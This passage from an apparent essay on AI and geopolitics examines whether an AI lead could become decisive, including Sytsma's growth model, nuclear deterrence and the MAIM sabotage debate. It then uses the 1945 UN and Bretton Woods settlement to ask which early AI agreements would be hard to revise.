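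Members of such a bloc would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from splitting off.

A company would need even faster economic growth for its lead to become decisive. In Forethought's example, an AI company with a monopoly on frontier systems acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against a world stock of about $400 trillion, and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. At the one-year doubling time that Forethought elsewhere expects soon after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion. Forethought acknowledges in a later note to the essay that faster doubling is more plausible if a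 burst of software progress comes first.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tests when a temporary head start turns into lasting dominance. His model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware. The gap in quality changes at the rate

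φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here Δx is the gap in quality and Δz the gap in effective deployment, both in logarithms, φ is the initial head start, and β measures how much a country learns from using its AI. The sign of λ matters most. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader, and if it is positive, the gap compounds, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

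A lead can also grow when λ is negative, because better AI encourages wider use, which teaches the developer how to build better AI. With enough hardware, this feedback outpaces copying if βρ exceeds the product of the two decay rates, where ρ is the effect of quality on deployment. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81. Both decay rates are 0.2, so their product is 0.04, and the gap widens. In another, which represents AI progress stalling, βρ is 0.005, the product of the decay rates is about 0.06, and the two sides converge.

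Sytsma ran thousands of 20-year simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Roughly 20 per cent converged, however long the head start was. Its length had more effect on the size of the gap. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, the leader ended at least 100 times richer in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one. Of all the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λ.

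These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed from the start that a lead would reinforce itself. The upper end of that range rests on a chain of guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would never spread to the follower. He acknowledges that several of his ranges have no precedent. The useful finding is that, in this model, a short head start rarely becomes overwhelming unless AI progress itself widens the gap.

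Runs with a positive λ took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, which is slower than much of the debate suggests. Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by constraining the leader's chips, supply chains and learning together. A vigorous response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. Acting much earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. The difference is partly a result of the model's set-up, since even the vigorous response lowers λ by only 0.06.

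### From better models to power over rivals

Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from coercion, and a country can be very rich without being able to give orders to a nuclear power. Several steps separate a better model from a decisive advantage, and the leader could fail at any of them.

A lead in AI would matter first in research, where an actor whose AI systems do the work of scientists could improve its models and weapons faster than anyone else. But more AI scientists help only if they have computers to run experiments on. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

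Theft could erase a lead in AI. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because the weights are just files. A rival with enough chips could run the copy at once, so a leader with poor security may only be funding its rival's research. But AI could also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AI systems do all the sensitive work, few or no people will know the secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit. He thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

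Cyber operations are the fastest way to use a lead, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The leading actor might disable a rival's data centres, power grid or military communications. A nuclear arsenal is harder to disable, because the defender can take simple countermeasures, such as keeping command systems off any network. The attack would also have to work the first time, on systems the attacker has never been able to fully test it against.

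New weapons take longer. Hendrycks and Khoja list missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but put more weight on the leader's ability to develop and field one breakthrough after another. Fielding weapons requires factories, however. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year implies that a rival three months behind on the same path would produce about 16 per cent less than the leader. An enormous lead in research may therefore produce only a small lead in the amount of equipment, unless the leader's designs are so much better that quantity hardly matters.

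Secure nuclear forces are the most serious obstacle to a decisive lead. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI will give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or a perfect defence against them. Such a strike is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways of delivering them. Even a state with massive economic and conventional military superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies from within.

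His argument is about AGI, but people who expect a decisive lead usually have in mind a system well beyond human ability. It is hard to rule out that such a system would find a way to track submarines or blind a command network. But a leader would have to risk its cities on that method working, against a rival that knew it was behind and had strong reason to add warheads. However, nuclear weapons protect only what a state already holds, so a leader that could not invade its rivals might still take almost everything that nobody yet owned.

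### Would rivals strike first?

Rivals who expected one actor to gain a decisive lead could act before it did. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres. They reasoned that if each side knew the other could do this, neither would try to race ahead, and both would have a reason to accept inspections.

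Hendrycks and Khoja base the case on how exposed AI projects are now. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. Protecting everything would take time that a company in a race does not have. Their specific trigger is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They expect that process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

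Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by degrees and no single step looks like an attack. It may be impossible to tell how far a rival's project has got or to be certain who sabotaged it, and its owners can rebuild a ruined data centre elsewhere. Sabotage may also invite retaliation, and they point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

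The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on what should trigger sabotage. It argues that by the time a state has deployed fully automated researchers, little may separate ordinary software work from a decisive breakthrough, and that earlier steps are hard for a foreign government to detect. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected threats of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections, or very good spies, to know when to carry out its threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same difficulty as its main objection to deterrence.

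MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. A delay can still change who is ahead. If an attack delays a project with a three-month lead by four months, its rival takes the lead and becomes the target.

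Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised what looks like the deepest problem with threatening sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so the threat adds little reason to stop. A government that gives its project a 10 per cent chance of surviving will still go ahead if it values success at more than nine times what it would lose by failing. A government that expects either world dominance or subjugation could easily value it that highly. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to extend beyond AI projects to deter states, which makes it far more dangerous.

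Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is pre-emption, so it needs neither secure retaliation nor proof of who did it. It could also be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and each round of interference would show how seriously others took its project. They argue that vague red lines can deter, as American ambiguity about responses to cyberattacks seems to have done, and that states would be tempted to strike whether or not anyone wrote rules for it. This last point is their best, but the temptation makes sabotage more likely without making it more stable. If the lead grows only in the last few months, as on the accelerating curve, the leader's rivals have to decide whether to attack while the measured gap still looks small.

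That makes even mistaken beliefs dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, observes that a state may attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike, even if the first strike is a technical fantasy. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. A faster race could reduce the risk of miscalculation that concerns Kreps while increasing the risk of accidents that concerns Brundage.

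Other proposals aim to make a rival's success less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand a crisis, instead of racing all-out for a first-mover advantage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war. Both approaches would help a follower that can safely wait, but resilience would help little if the leader's advantage is permanent.

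### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The one close precedent for a state holding a weapon of unmatched power that its main rival lacked is the US nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

Several prominent people wanted to take advantage of the years when only the United States had atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, said in October 1948 that the western nations would be more likely to get a lasting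 settlement without bloodshed if they made their demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Truman administration proposed a plan for international control, which failed, and it never issued an ultimatum.

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947, few aircraft able to carry them, and an army that had shrunk quickly after the war. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe. By then the monopoly had not prevented the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or the blockade of Berlin.

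Truman also had scruples about the bomb, telling officials in July 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His advisers did not think time was so short. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would most probably have their first bomb in mid-1953. The bomb they tested closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using details that Soviet spies had supplied.

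An AI leader would be in a different position from the United States during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Its rivals already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949, so threatening conquest would be far riskier than it was in 1947. The lead would probably last months instead of four years, and theft would close it faster than spying closed the American one. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, whereas a stolen model would run on any sufficient stock of chips.

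The atomic bomb, however, could not design its successor, build aircraft or staff an army, and shortages of these kinds held the United States back in 1947. An AI system that could do the work of engineers and factory workers would help its owner overcome them, though only as fast as new factories could be built. American presidents also controlled every American bomb, whereas private companies now own the leading AI models, so a government might have to gain control of the models at home before it could use them abroad.

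## What does the post-1945 settlement show about institutions founded in a short time?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but the institutions that the United States and its wartime allies designed just before it began have lasted more than eighty. They founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and what became the World Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, and had written the Charter of the United Nations (UN) by June 1945. Together these make up a settlement, a set of founding rules that the main powers agree on, including rules for changing them.

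### Short conferences, long preparation

The conferences themselves were quick. Delegates from 44 countries spent three weeks at Bretton Woods. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China then met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington from 21 August to 7 October 1944 and produced, in effect, the first draft of the UN Charter. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin committed the Soviet Union to joining the UN and demanded a veto for the great powers. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and 50 countries signed the Charter on 26 June.

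The drafting had started years earlier. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the State Department official Leo Pasvolsky began work on a postwar organisation in 1939, and from early 1942 a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By 29 December 1943 the American draft already had a small council in which the four great powers held a veto, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. Before the Bretton Woods conference, Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes, for Britain, had also spent more than two years on rival plans, and the final agreement was much closer to White's.

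The Charter has lasted nearly 500 times as long as the critical juncture if that was the San Francisco conference, and about 24 times as long if the juncture began in early 1942. Either ratio would satisfy Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, but the second better shows when people could still influence the result. By the time of the conference, a government with its own design for the Security Council was more than a year too late to have it considered.

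Van der Merwe and Hadshar call the conclusions of their Forethought note tentative. The note is based on about 20 hours of research, mainly in two books, and no specialist reviewed it. Its dates are easy to check, but its judgements about what could have gone differently deserve more caution.

### Why the planners did not wait for victory

Woodrow Wilson's failure to bring the United States into the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, was one reason to start work on the UN early. He had planned the League during the First World War, but he had to get the treaty through the Senate after it, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Roosevelt won Republican support for the general idea of an international organisation in 1943, while the Second World War was still on, and both houses passed resolutions in favour of one that autumn. He and Truman then gave senior Republicans major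 roles in the negotiations.

The State Department also campaigned for the plan at home, mailing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent by March 1945. British officials had shaped much of the design, but they let the Americans take the credit because they thought the plan would fail without American public support.

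The war also gave the United States leverage that peace would reduce. Its allies depended on American supplies and troops and still had an enemy to defeat. A state that needs help is more willing to accept an unwelcome voting rule than it will be once the danger has passed.

Few participants could insist on their terms for the UN Charter. The four powers that drafted it could block changes proposed by smaller countries. The US Congress would not accept a Charter without an American veto, and the Soviet Union would not accept one without a Soviet veto. When smaller states attacked the veto at San Francisco, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft to show them that defeating the veto would mean having no Charter. The Americans also had an advantage because they were reading other delegations' diplomatic cables.

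Citizens' groups won some changes, including a reference to education, a commission on human rights and a formal role for non-governmental organisations. But the State Department had chosen which groups to invite, leaving out isolationists and supporters of world government, and the conference ignored the groups' views on security and the veto.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of great-power veto was close to inevitable. That makes the veto a weak example of a critical juncture, since almost any later bargain among those powers would have included one. They see France's permanent seat as much more a matter of chance. Churchill apparently wanted another European power to balance American influence among the western allies, and France had to be talked into accepting. The seat is a better example of a critical juncture because no country has gained an additional permanent seat in the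 eight decades since.

They also suggest that the veto's wide reach came less from the Charter's text than from later practice. The Charter exempts "procedural" matters, but the powers soon treated very little as procedural. This account probably understates what the founders settled in 1945. In a joint statement at San Francisco, the sponsoring powers declared that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a question was procedural.

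### Why a winner would tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry tried to explain why a state that has just won a major war would accept rules that limit it. He compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victor can dominate the others, withdraw, or turn its temporary advantage into an order that others accept. The third choice appeals to a state that expects its advantage to shrink. It gives up some of what it could take now, and in return weaker states agree to rules that will still favour it when its advantage has shrunk.

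Suppose the leader could take 60 per cent of the gains from cooperation today but only 30 per cent a generation from now. Rules that give it 50 per cent now and 45 per cent later leave it with a total of 95 points over the two periods instead of 90. The others lose 5 points overall. They will still agree if they badly need the gains now, as the war-damaged countries of 1945 did, or if the rules spare everyone constant threats and bargaining.

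Weaker states must also believe that the leader will keep its word. Ikenberry argued that democracies are more convincing because outsiders can watch them make decisions and lobby to change those decisions. He also argued that institutions become harder to leave as people build their plans around them.

His theory fits the economic institutions and the western alliance better than it fits the Charter. A permanent member of the Security Council can help pass resolutions that bind every other country and can block any that would bind itself, so the Charter did little to restrain the powers that led its drafting. The Cold War is also a rival explanation for western unity. Countries that feared the Soviet Union had reason to stay close to the United States with or without shared rules, and the two causes are hard to separate because both were present over the same decades.

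### How the Charter protects itself

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVIII*), two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and then two-thirds of all member states (129 of 193) must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would therefore require the consent of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, and so would amending Article 108 itself.

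Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. (Van der Merwe and Hadshar say that either body can call one, but the article requires both.) But any change the conference recommends still needs the same ratifications as other amendments.

The founders also added a clause to the Charter for states that disliked the terms of 1945. If no review conference had met within ten years, the Assembly would consider calling one in 1955, when a simple majority and any seven Council members would be enough. That year the Assembly decided to hold a conference at an appropriate time and set up a committee to choose the date, but the conference has never met. The promise of later review may have made the Charter easier to sign, but it did not require states to reopen its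 terms.

In *Reviewing the UN Charter*, Ryan (2026) argues for calling the conference, though he concedes that the prospects for an amendment are bleak. He says a conference would give other countries a formal place to state the changes they want and would make the permanent members answer in public.

### One enlargement in eighty years

The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists every change to the text of the UN Charter, and all of them adjust the size of a body or a voting threshold. The most important one enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15. The General Assembly adopted it on 17 December 1963, and it took effect on 31 August 1965. Of the five permanent members, only the Republic of China voted for it. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified it within two years.

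Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN by then. Refusing them would have lost the permanent members goodwill, and accepting did them less harm. A decision now needed nine votes instead of seven, so if the five agreed, they had to win over four elected members rather than two. The elected members gained some power, since any seven of the ten could block a resolution, but the permanent members kept their veto. Privileged founders may therefore agree to share an institution if they keep their privileges.

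Later plans to add permanent members have not succeeded. An ninh Thủ đô's *Ấn Độ phản đối đề xuất thành viên thường trực ‘hạng hai’* reports that in 1997 Razali Ismail, then president of the General Assembly, proposed five new permanent members without a veto. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan formed the G4 to seek permanent seats. Зеркало.az's *Совет Безопасности после 1945 года* (2026) describes their current model, a Council of 25 or 26 members with six new permanent seats. The new permanent members would have no veto at first, but states could consider granting it after 15 years.

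Formal negotiations on Security Council reform have run through 17 annual rounds without a result. In July 2026 the General Assembly carried them over to another session, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. China welcomed the decision and called the talks "the only legitimate platform" for reform, Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) reports. It also wants them to proceed by consensus, which would give every country something close to a veto.

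No plan to enlarge the Security Council since 1963 has come to a vote in the General Assembly, so the five permanent members have not had to refuse one and are not to blame for all of this. They have still given critics reason to blame them. In November 2026 a senior Russian foreign ministry official, Kirill Logvinov, said that Russia would never approve limits on the veto, whatever the justification, as Soha's *Quan chức Nga nói gì về đề xuất* reports.

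Other states also disagree with one another. Sixty-five countries are enough to stop an amendment in an Assembly where all 193 vote. The 54 African members, who want permanent seats with a veto, come close to that number on their own. Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea, opposes any new permanent members. A Pakistani diplomat told the Assembly in October 2026 that more vetoes would increase the risk of paralysis, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026). India said the same day that permanent seats without a veto would create second-class members, although it supports the G4 model, under which new permanent members would begin without one. The founders' veto may also shape these disagreements, because reformers have to design plans that the five governments holding it might ratify.

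Most recently, the leaders of three of those governments, China, Russia and the United States, committed themselves on 19 November 2026 to "reform the U.N.", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention the veto or who should sit on the Council. Infobae's *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that the outcome could be an administrative reorganisation that leaves the veto intact.

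### What changed without an amendment

The Charter's wording has changed far less than the way states apply it. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. But the Council has long held that an abstention does not block a resolution, and the International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. A permanent member can now let a resolution pass without endorsing it, so the Council can act more often than the text seems to allow.

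The holder of a permanent seat has changed twice. Article 23 still names the Republic of China as a permanent member. Its government had ruled only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949 when the Assembly voted by 76 to 35, on 25 October 1971, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The United States opposed the change but could not veto it, because the Assembly treated the matter as a question of who represented an existing member.

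Russia took over the Soviet seat with even less formality. In Голос Америки's *Україна знову закликає позбавити Росію права вето в Радбезі ООН*, Volodymyr Yelchenko, a former Ukrainian diplomat who worked at Ukraine's UN mission at the time, says that Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General by letter on 24 December 1991 that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, and that the Assembly never voted on it. Ukrainian politicians and their supporters still dispute the seat, and did so again at a New York conference in December 2026.

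In both cases the privilege outlasted the government that had obtained it. The Allies gave China's veto to the Nationalist government, and it later passed to the Communists, who had fought the Nationalists in the civil war. Anyone who secures a permanent position in an AI settlement should expect their position to outlast them too.

In 2022 the Assembly added a rule requiring it to debate any veto within ten working days. It had held 21 such debates by late October 2026. The debates cannot overturn a veto, so the rule is a clear case of the layering that Thelen and Streeck describe. Infobae counts about 332 vetoes since 1945, including 164 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 95 by the United States.

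A veto can end an existing arrangement as well as preserve one. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara, and its own alternative also failed. The mandate of the UN mission there was due to expire the next day. *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, in The Rio Times, reports that nobody approved a new one and that local reports said a small UN team had begun to wind the mission down. Deadlock leaves the Charter in force because it has no expiry date, but it can close a mission whose mandate must be renewed each year. The drafters of an agreement therefore decide a great deal when they choose what happens if its members cannot agree.

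### The parts that failed

Several of the founders' plans were never carried out. They expected member states to provide armed forces that the Security Council could use against aggressors, under a Military Staff Committee. The Cold War prevented this, and the committee was effectively defunct by 1948. Van der Merwe and Hadshar point out that the prospect of a serious UN force presumably made the veto seem more important in 1945. The veto, which was supposed to control that force, remained even though the force was never created.

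The Bretton Woods monetary system worked for longer. Governments kept their currencies close to fixed rates against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. As the world economy grew, other countries accumulated far more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. On 15 August 1971 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would suspend the exchange. Governments tried to restore fixed rates that December, but by early 1973 the main currencies were floating.

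President Nixon did not ask the IMF's members for permission to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Amending the IMF's founding articles requires 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States still holds a little over 16 per cent, so it can block any amendment. That rule protected the American position inside the IMF, but it could not force the United States to keep exchanging dollars for gold. The IMF survived by taking on other work, mainly lending to governments in trouble, and its members later amended the articles to permit floating exchange rates.

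The parts of the 1945 order that lasted required less of governments than the parts that failed. A permanent member can keep the veto just by refusing to ratify a change. The UN force and the gold price required governments to keep supplying soldiers or bullion year after year, even when they no longer wanted to. A founding rule can last a very long time without much support if refusing to change it is enough to keep it in place.

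### The Baruch Plan as a near miss

The negotiators at San Francisco finished the UN Charter three weeks before the first atomic test on 16 July 1945. Truman had learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt died that April. The Charter therefore had no provisions for the technology that would dominate relations between the main countries that wrote it, and governments had to try to add them later.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic activities everywhere, from uranium mines onwards, and would inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

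The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

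The Baruch Plan is only partly convincing as a near miss. Governments did seriously consider a large change, since the only nuclear power had formally offered to hand its weapons programme to an international body. It is much less clear that the plan could have succeeded. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way, and although the plan won ten of twelve votes, it lacked the support of the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most.

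It was still a juncture in the sense that the same choice did not come back. After 1949, an agreement would have had to disarm two nuclear powers instead of one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious than international ownership. It accepted five countries' arsenals and aimed to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The Charter had made Baruch's plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. It had just secured a veto because it expected to be outvoted in the new organisation, and Baruch was asking it to give up that protection on atomic weapons, the most important military question of the time. A first settlement can limit the next one even on subjects its drafters knew nothing about.

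### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI institutions could also be founded quickly, but the fast negotiations of the 1940s came after slower preparation. If a crisis made governments willing to bargain over AI, they would probably start from whatever detailed draft already existed, as the delegates of 1944 did. This would give the most complete draft an advantage beyond its merits. As in the postwar settlement, dependence could also shape the founding rules. A country that controlled the supply of advanced chips, or access to the best models, could ask for concessions while others needed what it had. Founders would probably reserve privileges for themselves, and some countries might receive them for reasons as temporary as Churchill's wish for a French counterweight.

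The main difference from negotiations over AI is that the founders of 1945 had already won the war, or nearly so. Germany surrendered while the San Francisco conference was in session, and the defeated states had no say. The founders could also see which countries would be strongest after the war. Governments negotiating over AI would face undefeated rivals with nuclear weapons, and they might disagree about who was ahead. They would also need cooperation from companies, which the Allies did not need when they allocated seats on the Security Council.

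Ikenberry's argument gives a less obvious reason for doubt. In his account, the victor compromises because it expects its lead to shrink. If AI progress is steady and rivals are catching up, a leading country is in that position and has good reason to offer generous rules early. If its developers expect an intelligence explosion to multiply their lead, waiting looks better to them, and a bargain like the one in 1945 loses its appeal for the leader, whose consent it most needs. Rivals would want rules most urgently at that point, when the leader had the least interest in them. The leader might still settle if it were unsure which case it faced or feared losing control of its own systems.

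The comparison also suffers from the selection bias that Capoccia and Kelemen warn about, since anyone who looked only at the UN would conclude that hurried settlements last. The League of Nations had a similar origin. About 150 experts prepared for it during a world war, and the victors founded it soon afterwards. It failed to stop Japan, Italy or Germany in the 1930s, and the UN replaced it. Nuclear weapons may also partly explain the UN's survival, since they made the kind of war that ended the League far more dangerous to start.

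Eighty-one years is also too short a record to support claims about permanence. An institution with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year would survive that long about 44 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance about 92 per cent of the time. The Charter's record is compatible with either rate, but over a thousand years an institution would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving at the higher rate and about 37 per cent at the lower.

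The Charter has lasted without any power above its members to enforce it, which suggests that a settlement can be hard to revise without machines. But the lack of an enforcer also let its founders neglect their obligations while keeping their privileges. Machine enforcement of the kind MacAskill describes would prevent this. Nixon could end the gold promise in one evening because American officials had to carry it out. If machines that no single government controlled had held the gold and paid it out, the United States would have kept the promise for longer, at a price that no longer made sense.

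## Which early agreements about AI would be hard to revise?

The UN Charter's veto, written before the first atomic test, later made it harder to control nuclear weapons. Governments that settle rules for AI early could make a similar mistake. But if they wait until they understand the technology better, one of them may by then be strong enough to refuse any rules.

### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He advised choosing policies that are cheap to correct.

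In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value this flexibility. They considered a planner who could build on wild land now or later but could never restore it. A planner who treats the uncertain future benefits as certain to equal their average will build too readily, because he ignores what he would learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance to learn the quasi-option value.

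Suppose governments can either sign a permanent rule for AI now or wait ten years to decide. Signing now brings 10 units of benefit in the first decade. After that, the rule will be worth 50 units if it suits the technology and minus 40 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely.

| Choice | First decade | Afterwards, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a permanent rule now | 10 | 5 | 15 |
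| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then sign | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait ten years, learn which case holds, sign only if the rule suits | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Sign now and leave at no cost if the rule doesn't suit | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Signing now is worth 10 units more than waiting if nobody expects to learn anything in the meantime, but 10 units less if governments will know by the later date which case holds. The quasi-option value, the difference between the value of waiting with and without that knowledge, is 20 units.

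An agreement that parties can leave without penalty does best, but leaving usually carries one. If the penalty is 20 units, signing now is worth no more than waiting. At 40 units, leaving is as bad as staying under a bad rule, so the agreement is permanent in practice.

The example also assumes that governments will still be able to sign an agreement in ten years. If the chance that a leading power will refuse by then is more than 40 per cent, and having no agreement is valued at zero, adopting even the permanent rule now is better than waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that hard-to-reverse decisions could come in rapid succession, and that people cannot leave all of them for better AI systems to handle a few years later.

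### Bargains that need uncertainty

Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards no such contract would benefit both. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China.

In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of winning a decisive lead. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. Alternatively, they could agree now to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth

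½ ln 10,000 + ½ ln 1 = ln 100

so each country would swap it for a guaranteed 100 units. The deal offers fifty times that.

The same method gives the smallest guaranteed share that each side would accept at other odds:

| Chance that A would win | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 92% | 4,786 | 2 | 5,212 |
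| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The two sides can make some deal until the winner is certain, but they can agree to an equal split only while neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Waiting also reduces, on average, the amount they can divide. If the odds are even today and news next year will give one side a 92 per cent chance, that amount will fall from 9,800 to about 5,200, whichever side the news favours.

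The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and neither would accept 5,000. A ruler who wants the whole future to follow one ideology might value resources this way. The result also depends on both sides agreeing on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 6,300 units, and together they would demand more than the 10,000 available. Governments that cannot measure each other's progress could easily be this overconfident.

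The case for waiting is that learning which rules work helps everybody choose better ones. Forethought's argument for agreeing early is that the weaker side loses its bargaining power once people learn who will win. Together, these are a reason to agree on shares early and leave open what people do with them. Forethought similarly suggests that early deals could cover ownership and exclude plans for using the resources. But judging by the Security Council's permanent seats, shares also seem to be what founders are least willing to give up later.

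### Who would keep the bargain, and who would be left out?

A country that later became sure of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal, and the usual penalties of sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to it. A reader of the shorter version of Forethought's essay *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that stronger parties have often broken their promises in the past.

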